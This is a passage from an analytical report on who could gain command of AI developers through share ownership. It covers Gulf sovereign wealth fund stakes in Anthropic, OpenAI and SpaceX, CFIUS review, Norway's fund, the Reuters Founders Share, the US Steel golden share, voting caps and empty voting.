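Vanguard may still vote, including for an activist's candidates. It may also discuss how a board oversees its company, so it could ask an AI company's directors who is allowed to instruct the system. At the start of each meeting, however, it must tell the company that it does not intend to influence strategy or control. It must also say that its support for a director does not depend on the company doing anything they discuss.

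The SEC had already pushed managers in this direction. In February 2025 its staff warned that large investors might lose access to the simpler disclosure form for passive investors if they made their votes for directors conditional on a change in policy. That December President Trump ordered a review of the rules on proxy advisers.

BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the Texas suit. In May 2026 they were pressing the judge to narrow it, arguing that too many other markets and companies stood between their investments and the price of electricity (Perera, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*). Texas may stop leading the case. Its attorney general-elect, Nathan Johnson, plans to review every lawsuit that his predecessor, Ken Paxton, brought, and has signalled that he will drop some of the more controversial ones (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026,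 *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*). The other states could continue without Texas.

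## Gulf sovereign wealth funds and governments as shareholders

A *sovereign wealth fund* is a state-owned investment fund. Unlike an index fund, which buys whatever shares are on its list, it chooses its own investments, and the government behind it may want more from an AI company than dividends. Since 2024, funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia have put billions of dollars into OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's companies. The funds have far too few votes to take command of a superintelligence, but they supply money and data-centre sites that the developers might struggle to replace.

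### Who bought FTX's shares in Anthropic

Abu Dhabi was able to buy a large stake in Anthropic in 2024 because FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had gone bankrupt. FTX had paid $500 million for its Anthropic shares in 2021. By the time its bankruptcy managers came to sell them, the shares made up about 8% of Anthropic and were worth more than $1 billion, CNBC (2024) reported.

Anthropic's founders took no part in the talks over FTX's sale of its stake in the company. But two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, had the right to challenge potential buyers, according to PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*. Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer, and its executives cited national security.

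In March 2024 the managers agreed to sell two thirds of the stake, 29.5 million shares, to 24 buyers for $884 million. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which belongs to Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. According to CoinDesk (2024), it paid $500 million for 16,664,167 shares, or $30 each. That was more than half of the shares on sale and roughly 3% of Anthropic. The trading firm Jane Street spent $100 million (The Block, *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*), and funds managed by Fidelity also bought shares.

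These were Class B shares, which carried no votes, so no buyer, Saudi or otherwise, could have used them to choose a director. Anthropic must therefore have had another concern, perhaps its reputation or the influence an investor can have without voting. It did not publicly explain why Abu Dhabi's money was acceptable but Saudi Arabia's was not.

### Amodei's 2025 memo on Gulf money

By July 2025, Anthropic was itself seeking Gulf money. In a message to staff that WIRED obtained, Dario Amodei wrote that it had become "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without this money (CNBC (2025)). He thought the Middle East had more than $100 billion to invest. He admitted that taking money from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar would "enrich dictators", but called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business on. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s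 CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts this with his earlier argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

Amodei planned to limit the investors' leverage by offering them narrow, purely financial deals, according to Particle's *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*. According to WIRED's account of the memo, he opposed building large AI training centres in the Gulf because that would give authoritarian governments part of the supply chain, but he thought a minority shareholding was much less dangerous. He worried most about later funding rounds, because an investor who may provide more money next year has some "soft power" that makes it harder for the company to refuse other requests. He proposed to raise as much as he could without conditions and to hold firm if investors asked for any.

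The distinction between owning shares in an AI company and hosting its computers is sound, because a small shareholder has no direct access to the AI. The company could easily maintain that distinction while other investors wanted its shares, but would find it much harder in a year when they did not.

Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses Anthropic of a double standard. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, without mentioning that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. Biddle's criticism of Anthropic's candour is fair, but it would be a stronger argument about who commands the AI if the shares gave Abu Dhabi some say over it.

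### What the state funds own

Abu Dhabi's main AI investor is MGX, which Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 launched in 2024. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser (Semafor, *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic*, 2026). MGX has invested in three rival developers (Varghese, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, 2026). Zawya lists the Anthropic funding rounds that the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) joined. MEXC names the Gulf funds that backed Musk's companies before he combined them in SpaceX, and EnterpriseAM gives the stake of the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal and his firm, Kingdom Holding. For comparison, Singapore's fund GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

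| Investor | Company | When it invested | Known size | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala, through ATIC | Anthropic | March 2024 | $500m, roughly 3% at the time | None when bought |
| MGX | Anthropic | Two rounds in 2026, and the November listing | More than $20bn, at least 1.2% | At least 0.9% of the general vote, if all Class A |
| MGX | OpenAI | Several rounds up to March 2026 | Not public | No power to appoint directors |
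| MGX | xAI, now SpaceX | A $20bn round | Not public | Musk outvotes every other holder |
| QIA | Anthropic | Three rounds from September 2025 | Not public | Not public |
| QIA and the state funds of Saudi Arabia and Oman | Musk's companies, now SpaceX | Before the February 2026 merger | Not public | Musk outvotes every other holder |
| Kingdom Holding and Prince Alwaleed's office | SpaceX | Disclosed by June 2026 | 0.63%, about $8.3bn | About 0.1%, if all Class A |
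| GIC | Anthropic | Three rounds from September 2025 | Not public | Not public |

The figures for MGX's stake in Anthropic are based on a statement by an MGX spokesperson, who said the fund had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion when the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. The stake was therefore worth more than $20 billion, at a price that valued all of Anthropic at about $1,650 billion.

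MGX may also have taken over the shares that Mubadala's company bought from FTX. MGX was in talks to put hundreds of millions of dollars into the February round, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). Anthropic's value has risen a little more than fourfold since then, so an investment of that size would have gained about $3 billion. Most of the $20 billion must come from much larger or much earlier purchases.

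None of these investors is known to have a seat on a developer's board. Investors in private companies often have a contractual right to regular financial information, but that right usually ends when the company lists its shares. Anthropic called Qatar a "significant" investor in its September 2025 round (Bloomberg).

Saudi Arabia's holdings may grow. Its Public Investment Fund had shown interest in buying more before SpaceX listed. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Has Discussed Raising Money From Saudi Arabia, Indian Investors* that OpenAI has also talked to the fund about raising money.

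### What the funds get by supplying money and sites

OpenAI's latest funding round is an example of the situation Amodei worried about. OpenAI had hoped to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion before it lowered both figures. A group of UAE investors that includes MGX will contribute the most, investing billions of dollars, according to *阿聯酋成為OpenAI新一輪集資計劃最大投資者*, a report in Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞. SoftBank and Coatue were discussing hundreds of millions each. In the same week, Sam Altman appeared with senior Emirati officials in Abu Dhabi to announce a plan to use OpenAI's technology in energy production.

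If the UAE group bought the entire $20 billion round, it would get about 1.6% of OpenAI and no power to appoint directors. But the round has already shrunk by a third, and losing its largest investor would be a serious setback. OpenAI therefore has a reason to keep the UAE happy, apart from any shareholder votes. Anthropic is in a stronger position for now because its listing left it with plenty of cash.

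Gulf states also offer land and electricity. In May 2025, OpenAI and G42 announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi. That November, xAI agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, an AI company owned by the Public Investment Fund. MGX and its partners have also bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator. MGX is planning up to three gigawatts of data centres in France, and the AI developer Mistral will get priority access to them.

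Hosting the computers that run a superintelligence could bring a state much closer to commanding it than owning 1% of the company would. The host government could cut off the electricity or send soldiers into the building. An obedient superintelligence would still follow its authorised commander, so the soldiers would have to force the staff to hand over control or find a way to change the AI's settings themselves. They might also copy the model and run it elsewhere. A developer could reduce these risks by keeping its most capable models at home and running weaker ones abroad.

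The dependence is mutual. These data centres need advanced chips, mostly from American companies, and the US Commerce Department can refuse to license their export. A Gulf state that seized an American AI would probably get no more chips. That prospect would strongly deter a state that still needs new chips, but perhaps not a government that thinks it has just taken command of a superintelligence.

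### When the United States reviews a foreign stake

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, examines foreign investments for risks to national security. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* raised the possibility of CFIUS intervening in the FTX sale.

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Its regulations define control as the power to decide important matters, whether that power comes from votes, board seats or a contract, and set no minimum percentage. A holding of 10% or less of the votes is exempt if the investor bought it purely as a passive investment.

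Since a 2018 law widened its powers, CFIUS can also review some investments that fall well short of control. The business must work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, which probably covers the leading AI developers. The investment must also give the foreign investor at least one of the following:

- access to technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's place, or the right to nominate someone to either;
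- a part in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares.

A fund can therefore stay outside this part of the rules by refusing all three and taking only shares and financial reports. Ordinary votes don't count unless they add up to control, so a state fund could hold 5% of Microsoft and vote against its directors without a review. If the same fund joined a campaign to replace the whole board, it might lose the exemption for passive investors.

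Most investors may choose whether to notify CFIUS. An investor must file if a foreign government owns at least 49% of the investor and the investor is buying at least 25% of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses. Some deals involving export-controlled technology also require a filing. The committee has 45 days to review a deal and usually up to 45 more to investigate it. The president then has 15 days to decide whether to block it. CFIUS can also examine a deal that nobody reported to it, even after the deal has closed. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that US officials had made a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco sell its stake in Rain AI, a chip start-up that Sam Altman had backed.

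These rules deal fairly well with a foreign government that tries to buy command openly. They are weaker against the soft power in Amodei's memo, because an investor's hope of a favour next year isn't a reportable right. They also don't cover a data centre in Abu Dhabi, because it isn't an investment in an American business. The US government would have to use export controls there.

The review also depends on the independence of the people who carry it out. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* describes how investors linked to the UAE put half a billion dollars into World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Donald Trump's inauguration. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs MGX, backed the investment. The report counts at least ten later decisions by the administration that helped the UAE. It comes from the president's political opponents,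 and the administration had other motives for some of those decisions, since American companies wanted to sell chips to the Gulf. Still, a state that wanted command of an AI might find it easier to win over the government that reviews its purchases than to find a gap in the rules.

### How state funds behave as owners

Economists have studied sovereign wealth funds mostly as investors in listed companies. Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson, in *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), compared 1,018 purchases by state funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 purchases by private financial investors. Share prices rose when either kind of investor bought in, but by 2.67 percentage points less when the buyer was a state fund. Over the next three years, companies that state funds had bought into earned lower returns on their assets and grew more slowly.

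The gap was larger when a fund took a board seat, and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. Bortolotti and his colleagues concluded that political influence makes companies less valuable. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the government gets a private benefit and the other shareholders bear part of the cost.

A different explanation is that state funds pick companies that are already in trouble. Jason Kotter and Ugur Lel found in *Friends or Foes?* (2011) that these funds tend to choose large companies that have been performing badly. The funds in their data behaved much like other passive institutions and had little long-term effect on profits or governance. Bortolotti and his colleagues adjusted for differences between the companies, but no adjustment can rule out this explanation completely.

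In *Bilateral Political Relations and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment* (2012), April Knill, Bong-Soo Lee and Nathan Mauck found that sovereign wealth funds favour countries with which their own governments have weaker relations. Private investors would normally avoid such countries, so politics seems to affect the funds' choices. The funds may be trying to improve those relations, or to gain influence over a government that might otherwise ignore them.

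These studies all cover ordinary companies, where a state could gain little from control except jobs, technology or prestige. They give some reason to worry more about a fund that has a board seat and is run by a security official than about a passive fund.

### How Norway's fund votes

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, shows that a state can be an open and fairly predictable shareholder. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and its rules bar it from holding more than 10% of the votes in any one company. It publishes its votes five days before each meeting, so other investors can read its reasons before they vote.

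In November 2025 Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned a little over 1% of Tesla, announced that it would vote against a stock award for Musk. It objected to the award's size, the dilution of other shareholders and Tesla's dependence on one person. Shareholders approved the award with more than three quarters of the votes cast, so the fund's opposition did not change the result.

The fund had also voted against an earlier pay award for Musk in 2024. That autumn Musk turned down a dinner invitation from its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, and complained in a text message that Tangen had refused him a favour. The fund had to release the messages under Norway's freedom of information law. No such law would make MGX release its correspondence with an AI company's chief executive.

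At Microsoft, where it held about 1.35% of the shares, the fund said it would vote against Satya Nadella's reappointment as board chairman and in favour of a report on the risks of operating in countries with poor human rights records. The fund was voting on behalf of a foreign state on how an AI company should be run, and this caused little alarm. Norway is a small democracy and an American ally, and a shareholder with 1.35% of the votes can't do much alone.

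Politics still influences Norway's sovereign wealth fund, despite the fund's openness. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules under which the fund sells shares, partly because they might have forced it to sell its shares in large technology companies over their work for Israel. Other governments could change their funds' rules too, and a passive fund might become active if its government came to believe that one of the companies it invests in was about to build a superintelligence.

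### The US government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the American government became one of Intel's largest shareholders. It bought 433 million shares, just under 10% of the chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, mostly in grants it had promised but not yet paid. It also got a warrant to buy another 5% if Intel ever gives up majority ownership of its chip factories.

The US government owns a tenth of Intel. It took no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote its shares with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It is therefore less free to oppose a director than Norway is at Microsoft, where it owns 1.35%.

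This agreement makes Intel's board harder to remove. Suppose a challenger runs a full slate of candidates and holders of 72% of the other shares vote. If the government always votes its 10% for the board, the challenger needs nearly 58% of the other votes cast, instead of just over half. A government that took similar stakes in AI companies would help whoever already commanded the AI, even if it meant to stay neutral.

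The government had influence over Intel before it owned a share. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan met the president and kept his job, and then Intel agreed to sell the stake. Intel later warned investors that the government's powers over laws and regulations could limit what the company does for its other shareholders. (In June 2025 the government had also taken a golden share in US Steel, which gives it vetoes over named decisions instead of ordinary votes.)

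No public proposal has yet led the government to take a similar stake in a leading AI developer. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in the growth from AI, partly by investing in AI companies. If the fund always voted its shares in support of the existing boards, as the government does at Intel, it would protect them from challengers. If politicians could direct its votes, the party in office could use them to influence who commands a superintelligence. The fund could avoid both problems by holding non-voting shares, and people would still receive the profits.

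### Whether shared ownership would make rivals less hostile

Foreign stakes might also make the world safer, because a state that expects a share of the profits from another country's superintelligence has less reason to sabotage it or race to build its own. The argument resembles the claim that an index fund owning two competitors has less reason to want them to compete hard.

The size of the stake matters a great deal. Suppose a foreign state owns a fraction *s* of an AI company worth *L*, and could destroy the company for a strategic gain worth *G* to itself. Its shares give it a reason to hold back only if

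*sL* > *G*.

A state that owned 1.2% of a company worth $1,650 billion would lose about $20 billion if sabotage made the shares worthless. If the sabotage were worth $500 billion to the state, it would need to own about 30% of the company for the loss to deter it. The known Gulf stakes are far smaller, so they can prevent only fairly minor hostility. Emirati institutions also continue to develop their own AI models despite the UAE's stakes.

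Stakes also do little to keep the peace if the most dangerous rivals have none. China, the country American officials worry about most, has no comparable holding in these companies, and American reviewers would be very unlikely to let it buy one.

The risk of losing foreign assets doesn't always deter a government from going to war. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though its central bank kept reserves where its opponents could seize them, and Western governments then froze about $300 billion of them. Russia's leaders may not have expected a freeze on that scale.

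A foreign shareholder also has to believe that it will be paid. Whoever commands a superintelligence might be able to ignore the courts that enforce dividends, and the American government could freeze a foreign state's shares at any time. Rivals who doubted that they would be paid would have the same reasons to race or sabotage as they had before they held shares.

A Gulf state currently seems unlikely to gain command of a superintelligence by buying shares, because the shares that control OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are not for sale on the exchange. The risk would be greater at a company like Microsoft, where every share has an equal vote, although a fund would need CFIUS's consent long before it had a majority. Nick Bostrom's proposal for worldwide ownership of AGI companies would address this risk by capping each country's holding. Neither a cap nor CFIUS would stop a state from gaining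 influence over a developer by lending it money or leasing it property.

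## Reuters and US Steel: limits on who may hold or vote control shares

A company or a government can limit who may own or vote a company's shares, so that the highest bidder does not automatically get control. The news agency Reuters adopted one of the strictest limits in 1984, but in 2008 its guardians let one family take more than half of the company. In 2025 the US government accepted the sale of US Steel to a Japanese company and took a veto over what the new owner could do. Both methods could restrict the sale of command over a superintelligence, but their effect would depend heavily on who could waive the limit or use the veto.

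### The Founders Share and the 15% limit

Reuters's owners adopted principles in 1941 to protect its independence. One was that no single interest, group or faction should dominate the agency (Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, 2018). By 1984 the owners, mostly newspaper publishers, wanted to list Reuters on the stock exchange, where anybody could have bought control. They therefore added two defences (Thomson Corporation, 2007).

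One limit barred anyone from holding 15% or more of the shares. If somebody reached that level, the directors had to order that holder to sell the excess, and the holder lost their votes until they sold it.

The other was a single *Founders Share*, which belonged to a separate company run by trustees. If the trustees believed that someone had gained or was seeking control of 30% of the votes, the share would carry enough votes to pass or defeat any resolution, even against a buyer who held every ordinary share. The trustees could also veto changes to the rules that protected the principles.

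The Founders Share could pass resolutions as well as block them, so during a takeover attempt the trustees could have elected the whole board. At an AI company, that would give them command. The trustees could use these votes when they themselves believed that someone was seeking control, so a group that had won over most of them might have claimed to see a bid in order to use the votes.

Rupert Murdoch, the newspaper owner and a Reuters director, reportedly exceeded the 15% cap around the time of the listing. The trustees said they would sell the excess if he didn't, and he sold it. This account comes from Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, a later chairman of the trustees, who heard it from his predecessor and repeats it in *Principles and power*, an article on The Baron, a website for former Reuters staff.

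### How the Thomson family got more than half of Reuters

In May 2007 Thomson, a Canadian information company, agreed to buy Reuters for about £8.7 billion. The offer was roughly 43% above Reuters' share price before news of the talks. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, controlled about 70% of Thomson and would own 53% of the combined business, more than three times the cap.

The trustees could have stopped the deal. Reuters's chairman, Niall FitzGerald, told investors that it would not have gone ahead without their agreement, according to Thomson Reuters' *Thomson-Reuters Conference Call* (2007). Instead they exempted Woodbridge from the limits for as long as the Thomson family controls it. In return, under a draft of Reuters Founders Share Company's *Reuters Trust Principles Support Agreement* (2008), Woodbridge had to

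- vote in line with the principles, and tell the trustees how it would vote at least ten days before a meeting;
- hold back its votes on a disputed matter until three arbitrators had ruled;
- ask for a shareholders' meeting whenever the trustees wanted one;
- get the trustees' consent before selling shares to anyone whose stake would break the 15% limit.

If Woodbridge's stake falls to 35% or less, the trustees regain their original voting power. Reuters's shareholders had little reason to refuse a large premium, and 99.84% of the shares they voted were in favour (Reuters 2008).

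### Whether the trustees failed

Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007) reported that unions had accused Reuters of "riding a coach and horses" through the principles. NewsWatch's *Reuters trustees say sale won’t hurt journalism* (2007) quoted a letter in which the unions asked why anyone should respect the other principles if the trustees would set aside the 15% limit for the Thomsons.

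Ellemann-Jensen defended the trustees' approval of the deal by citing another principle, which required Reuters to have the resources to remain a leading news service. He said the company no longer had them. It had sold its paintings and then its headquarters, and he said it would have continued "down the drain" if the trustees had refused the deal. He also thought the Thomsons already ran their businesses by similar principles.

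In *Principles and power*, published on the same website, former Reuters journalist Graves recalls that the company described its finances quite differently at the time. In 2007 it announced that its last six months had been the best for new sales in more than five years. This makes it harder to argue that the trustees had no choice, though six good months do not show that Reuters could have competed with Bloomberg for another decade.

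The procedure worked as designed, since nobody took over Reuters without the trustees' consent, and the trustees got enforceable promises in return. But the trustees gave up more than they needed to. The exemption has no end date, and its only limit is that Woodbridge may not buy so many shares that the company loses its stock market listing. Woodbridge's *Schedule 13D* (2026) puts the family companies' stake at 70.6%. An exemption that allowed 53% and expired after ten years would have let the trustees judge the family's record before deciding whether to renew.

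The trustees kept some bargaining power. When Thomson Reuters sold most of its financial data business to the investment firm Blackstone in 2018, the trustees gained a right to veto any sale of the news agency, and the buyer signed a 30-year contract to pay for Reuters news. But The Baron's *Thomson and Reuters* argues that the agency's values have eroded steadily since Thomson's takeover, and cites the company's decision to sign a British pledge of support for the armed forces.

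An AI developer's trustees might also accept a buyer because the company was short of money for chips. But arbitrators might be unable to enforce the new owner's promises if that owner commanded a superintelligence.

### US Steel's golden share

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in 2023 to buy US Steel for $55 a share, a 40% premium (S&P Global). President Joe Biden blocked the sale in January 2025 on national security grounds. In June, Donald Trump lifted the ban on condition that the companies sign a security agreement with the government (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). Nippon completed the purchase on 18 June for about $14 billion.

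The agreement gave the government a *golden share*, which carries vetoes over named decisions and the right to appoint one director, according to Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*. US Steel needs the president's consent before it

- cuts the investment it promised in the agreement;
- changes its name or moves its headquarters;
- moves its legal home, production or jobs abroad;
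- closes or idles an American plant, in most circumstances;
- makes a large purchase of an American competitor.

Any action by US Steel without the required consent is legally void, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. The charter gives the consent powers to Trump by name while he is president, and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce departments. A White House official said that later presidents could also exercise the veto themselves (Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025)). In November 2025 Trump delegated the consent powers to William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official, and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department, as the government's director. He kept the right to change both appointments (Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*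 (2025)).

The golden share has already changed one decision. In September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the golden share to prevent this (Associated Press' *White House says it blocked U.S. Steel’s decision to stop processing steel* (2025)), and US Steel reversed the decision. The White House said it had succeeded "with the threat" of the golden share (TTNews (2025)), so the president didn't need to cast a formal veto.

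The veto also affects decisions that are not on the list. During US Steel's pay talks in 2026, labour experts told Bloomberg Law that the union had gained some job protection without bargaining for it, according to an article republished by Portside, *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). They also thought the company might offer less on wages and healthcare, because it could no longer adjust its investments freely if business worsened. The golden share does not stop US Steel from moving work to non-union plants within the country, which the union had feared most.

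A government could ask for a similar share in an AI developer and add changes to who may instruct the AI to the list of decisions. A buyer could then own every other share and still lack the legal right to take command. But the AI follows its authorised commander, so declaring a change void would do little good if staff had already made it. The government would need a technical way to block the change, such as a key required to alter the settings.

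### Seven ways to restrict control shares

Companies and governments use several other restrictions, and each stops a different kind of purchase.

| Restriction | Example | Purchase it stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion on transfer: a share loses its extra votes when sold | SpaceX's Class B shares | A private purchase of the founder's extra votes | A better commander cannot buy them either |
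| First-refusal right: insiders can buy shares before an outsider does | The Hermès family's holding company | A sale by one relative to a rival | Insiders must find the money, and sellers may attract fewer bids |
| Ownership cap: nobody may hold more than a set part of the shares | Reuters, 15% | Any larger stake | The company cannot easily accept a rescuer |
| Voting cap: votes above a set level do not count | Volkswagen, 20% until 2008 | A purchase of votes above the cap | Large investors carry risk without an equal say |
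| Votes that grow with holding time | Many French companies, two votes after two years | A quick purchase of control | Founders and governments gain votes without paying |
| Non-voting stock | Snap's 2017 listing | A takeover through the stock market | Public investors cannot remove anyone |
| Golden share | US Steel | A takeover, if it is on the list of decisions the holder can veto | The company must satisfy the holder on other matters too |

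A shareholder whose votes are capped can still cast a larger share of the votes than the cap suggests. Suppose a buyer owns 60% of a company but can vote only 20%, and the other shareholders own 40%. If all of them vote, the buyer casts 20 of every 60 votes, or 33%. If only half of them vote, the buyer casts 20 of every 40, or 50%.

Extra votes for long-term holders mainly delay a takeover. If every existing shareholder has two votes per share and a new buyer has one, the buyer needs more than two thirds of the shares to win a fully attended election. After two years the buyer also has two votes per share, and a majority of the shares is again enough. That delay could matter a great deal if a company expects to build a superintelligence within those two years.

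A well-funded holder can secure these votes, as the French government did at the carmaker Renault. A 2014 French law gave double votes to long-term shareholders of listed companies unless two thirds of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting rejected them. In 2015 the government temporarily raised its stake in Renault from about 15% to almost 20% before the shareholders voted. About 60% of the votes cast were for keeping one vote per share, less than the two thirds needed, so the government gained double votes.

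First-refusal rights work best when the holders agree among themselves. In 2010 the luxury group LVMH revealed that it had acquired 17% of its rival Hermès. Members of the family that controlled Hermès responded by putting just over half of the shares into a holding company that would not sell for 20 years and that has the first right to buy other shares family members want to sell. LVMH later gave up its stake. But the founders of an AI company worth $2 trillion would need $100 billion to match an offer for only 5% of it.

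### The European Court's ruling on Volkswagen

Governments in the European Union cannot impose these restrictions freely. A 1960 German law capped any shareholder's votes in the carmaker Volkswagen at 20%. It also required a majority of more than 80% for major decisions, instead of Germany's usual 75%. The state of Lower Saxony owned about a fifth of Volkswagen, so it could block these decisions alone. The law also let the federal government and Lower Saxony each appoint two members of the supervisory board as long as they held shares.

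In October 2007, in *Commission v Germany*, the European Court of Justice held that these rules broke the EU's guarantee of free movement of capital. The rules gave public authorities more influence than their investment justified and discouraged investors from other countries. Germany argued that the rules protected workers and small shareholders, but the court found that Germany had not shown why they were necessary for either purpose.

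Germany repealed the cap and the appointment rights in 2008 but kept the 80% rule. The court accepted this in 2013, because it had objected to the 80% rule only in combination with the cap. The carmaker Porsche had been buying shares to take over Volkswagen, but it ran short of money, and Volkswagen ended up buying Porsche's car business. Even so, the Porsche and Piëch families' holding company now has just over half of Volkswagen's votes. The court had wanted to open Volkswagen to investors generally, but removing the cap helped the families take control.

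The ruling applies to restrictions that governments impose, and leaves companies much freer to write similar terms into their own charters. A government that capped votes in an AI developer would have a better argument than Germany had, because EU law allows restrictions that public security requires. It would still have to show that the cap was no stricter than necessary.

### Voting without owning: Perry Capital and Mylan

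Most of these restrictions are based on the assumption that people who vote shares also gain or lose with the company. *Empty voting* means casting votes on shares whose economic risk the voter has passed to someone else.

In 2004 the drug company Mylan agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals by giving King's shareholders 0.9 of a Mylan share for each of theirs. Investors thought Mylan was paying too much, so its share price fell while King's rose. The hedge fund Perry Capital owned 7 million King shares and wanted the merger to go ahead, so it bought 9.9% of Mylan, about 26.6 million shares, to vote for the deal. It then made contracts under which banks would compensate it if Mylan's shares fell and receive the gain if they rose.

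Suppose, in round numbers, that the merger would lower the price of a Mylan share from $18 to $15 and raise the price of a King share from $10.50 to $13.50.

| Position | Effect of the merger |
|---|---|
| Perry's 7 million King shares | +$21m |
| Perry's 26.6 million Mylan shares | −$79.8m |
| Perry's contracts with the banks | +$79.8m |
| Perry in total | +$21m |
| All other Mylan shareholders | About −$727m |

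Under the contracts, Perry, Mylan's largest shareholder, would have gained from a merger that hurt the other shareholders. Without them, it would have lost $58.8 million and had good reason to vote against the deal. The investor Carl Icahn, who owned nearly as much of Mylan and opposed the merger, sued Perry. The merging companies abandoned the deal in early 2005, before Mylan's shareholders could vote. In 2009 Perry paid $150,000 to settle an SEC complaint that it had disclosed its stake too late.

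The legal scholars Henry Hu and Bernard Black analysed the case in *The New Vote Buying* (2006). They pointed out that Perry's King shares made its overall economic interest in Mylan negative, so the more Mylan overpaid for King, the more Perry would profit. They also described the reverse practice, *hidden ownership*, in which an investor has the economic interest in shares without officially holding them and can often obtain the votes when it needs them. LVMH built much of its Hermès stake this way. Hu and Black mainly proposed that investors disclose their votes and economic interests together, so that others could see when the two diverged.

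Empty voting weakens the protection that Grossman and Hart found in one share, one vote. In their condition, a harmful buyer must have private benefits greater than *a*(*V* − *W*), the buyer's own loss on the shares. If the buyer passes a fraction *h* of that loss to someone else, the condition becomes

*Z* > (1 − *h*) × *a*(*V* − *W*) + the cost of the contracts.

In the earlier example, the buyer of half of the $2,000 billion AI company lost $150 billion. If the buyer passed 90% of that loss on to banks, it would lose only $15 billion, plus the cost of the contracts. Banks would hardly take on the risk of $900 billion of shares in one company, particularly if they suspected the buyer's plans. But empty voting could decide a close election. The last contested seat at Exxon was decided by 1.7% of the shares, and 1.7% of this company would be worth $34 billion.

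An investor may be able to borrow those shares instead of buying them. A company sets a *record date* before each meeting, and whoever holds a share on that date can generally vote it, even after selling it or returning it to a lender. Borrowing $34 billion of shares for a week at an assumed fee of 0.3% a year would cost about $2 million. The borrower would also have to put up more than $34 billion as security, which it would get back. Lenders can refuse to lend their shares, or recall them, before an important vote, but only if they know it is important.

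Some economists think this trade in votes can help. Susan Christoffersen and colleagues, in *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation* (2007), found that share lending rises on record dates, but that borrowers pay almost nothing extra for the votes on average. They suggest that uninformed shareholders are willing to pass their votes to better-informed ones who want the same result. That reasoning fails when the borrower wants command of an AI for private ends, because the lenders don't share those ends.

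### Other ways round the limits

A buyer who cannot buy a control share may be able to buy the company that owns it. Someone who took over Woodbridge would control Thomson Reuters without buying any of its shares. The 2008 agreement guards against this by ending Woodbridge's exemption if the Thomson family loses control of Woodbridge. It also treats passing on the "economic exposure" of shares as a transfer, which makes some hidden ownership harder. The company that holds Anthropic's Class F share would need similar terms to prevent outsiders from buying into it.

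Contracts can also give an outsider much of what ownership would. China restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses, so foreign investors in companies such as Alibaba have bought shares in an offshore company. Contracts give that company control over the Chinese businesses and a claim on their profits. Chinese courts might not enforce these contracts, so they are weaker than ownership. But someone buying command of an AI might need a contract to hold for only a short time. An agreement to run a copy of the system, or to manage its access keys, could give that buyer more control than a third of the votes would.

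The easiest way around such a rule may be to persuade whoever can waive it. Reuters had 18 trustees in 2007, so if a simple majority could grant the exemption, Thomson needed to convince ten people to get past defences that no amount of share buying would have overcome. Nippon persuaded a US president after his predecessor had refused. Both companies won by making promises about how they would behave, and a buyer with worse intentions could make the same promises.

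A buyer would find persuasion harder if a second body, such as a court or the employees, also had to approve. Reuters already has an unusual safeguard against a buyer filling the trustees' board with allies, since the committee that nominates trustees includes two judges of the European Court of Human Rights. But the judges can do little if the existing trustees sincerely believe a buyer's promises.

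### How limits on sale protect the current commander

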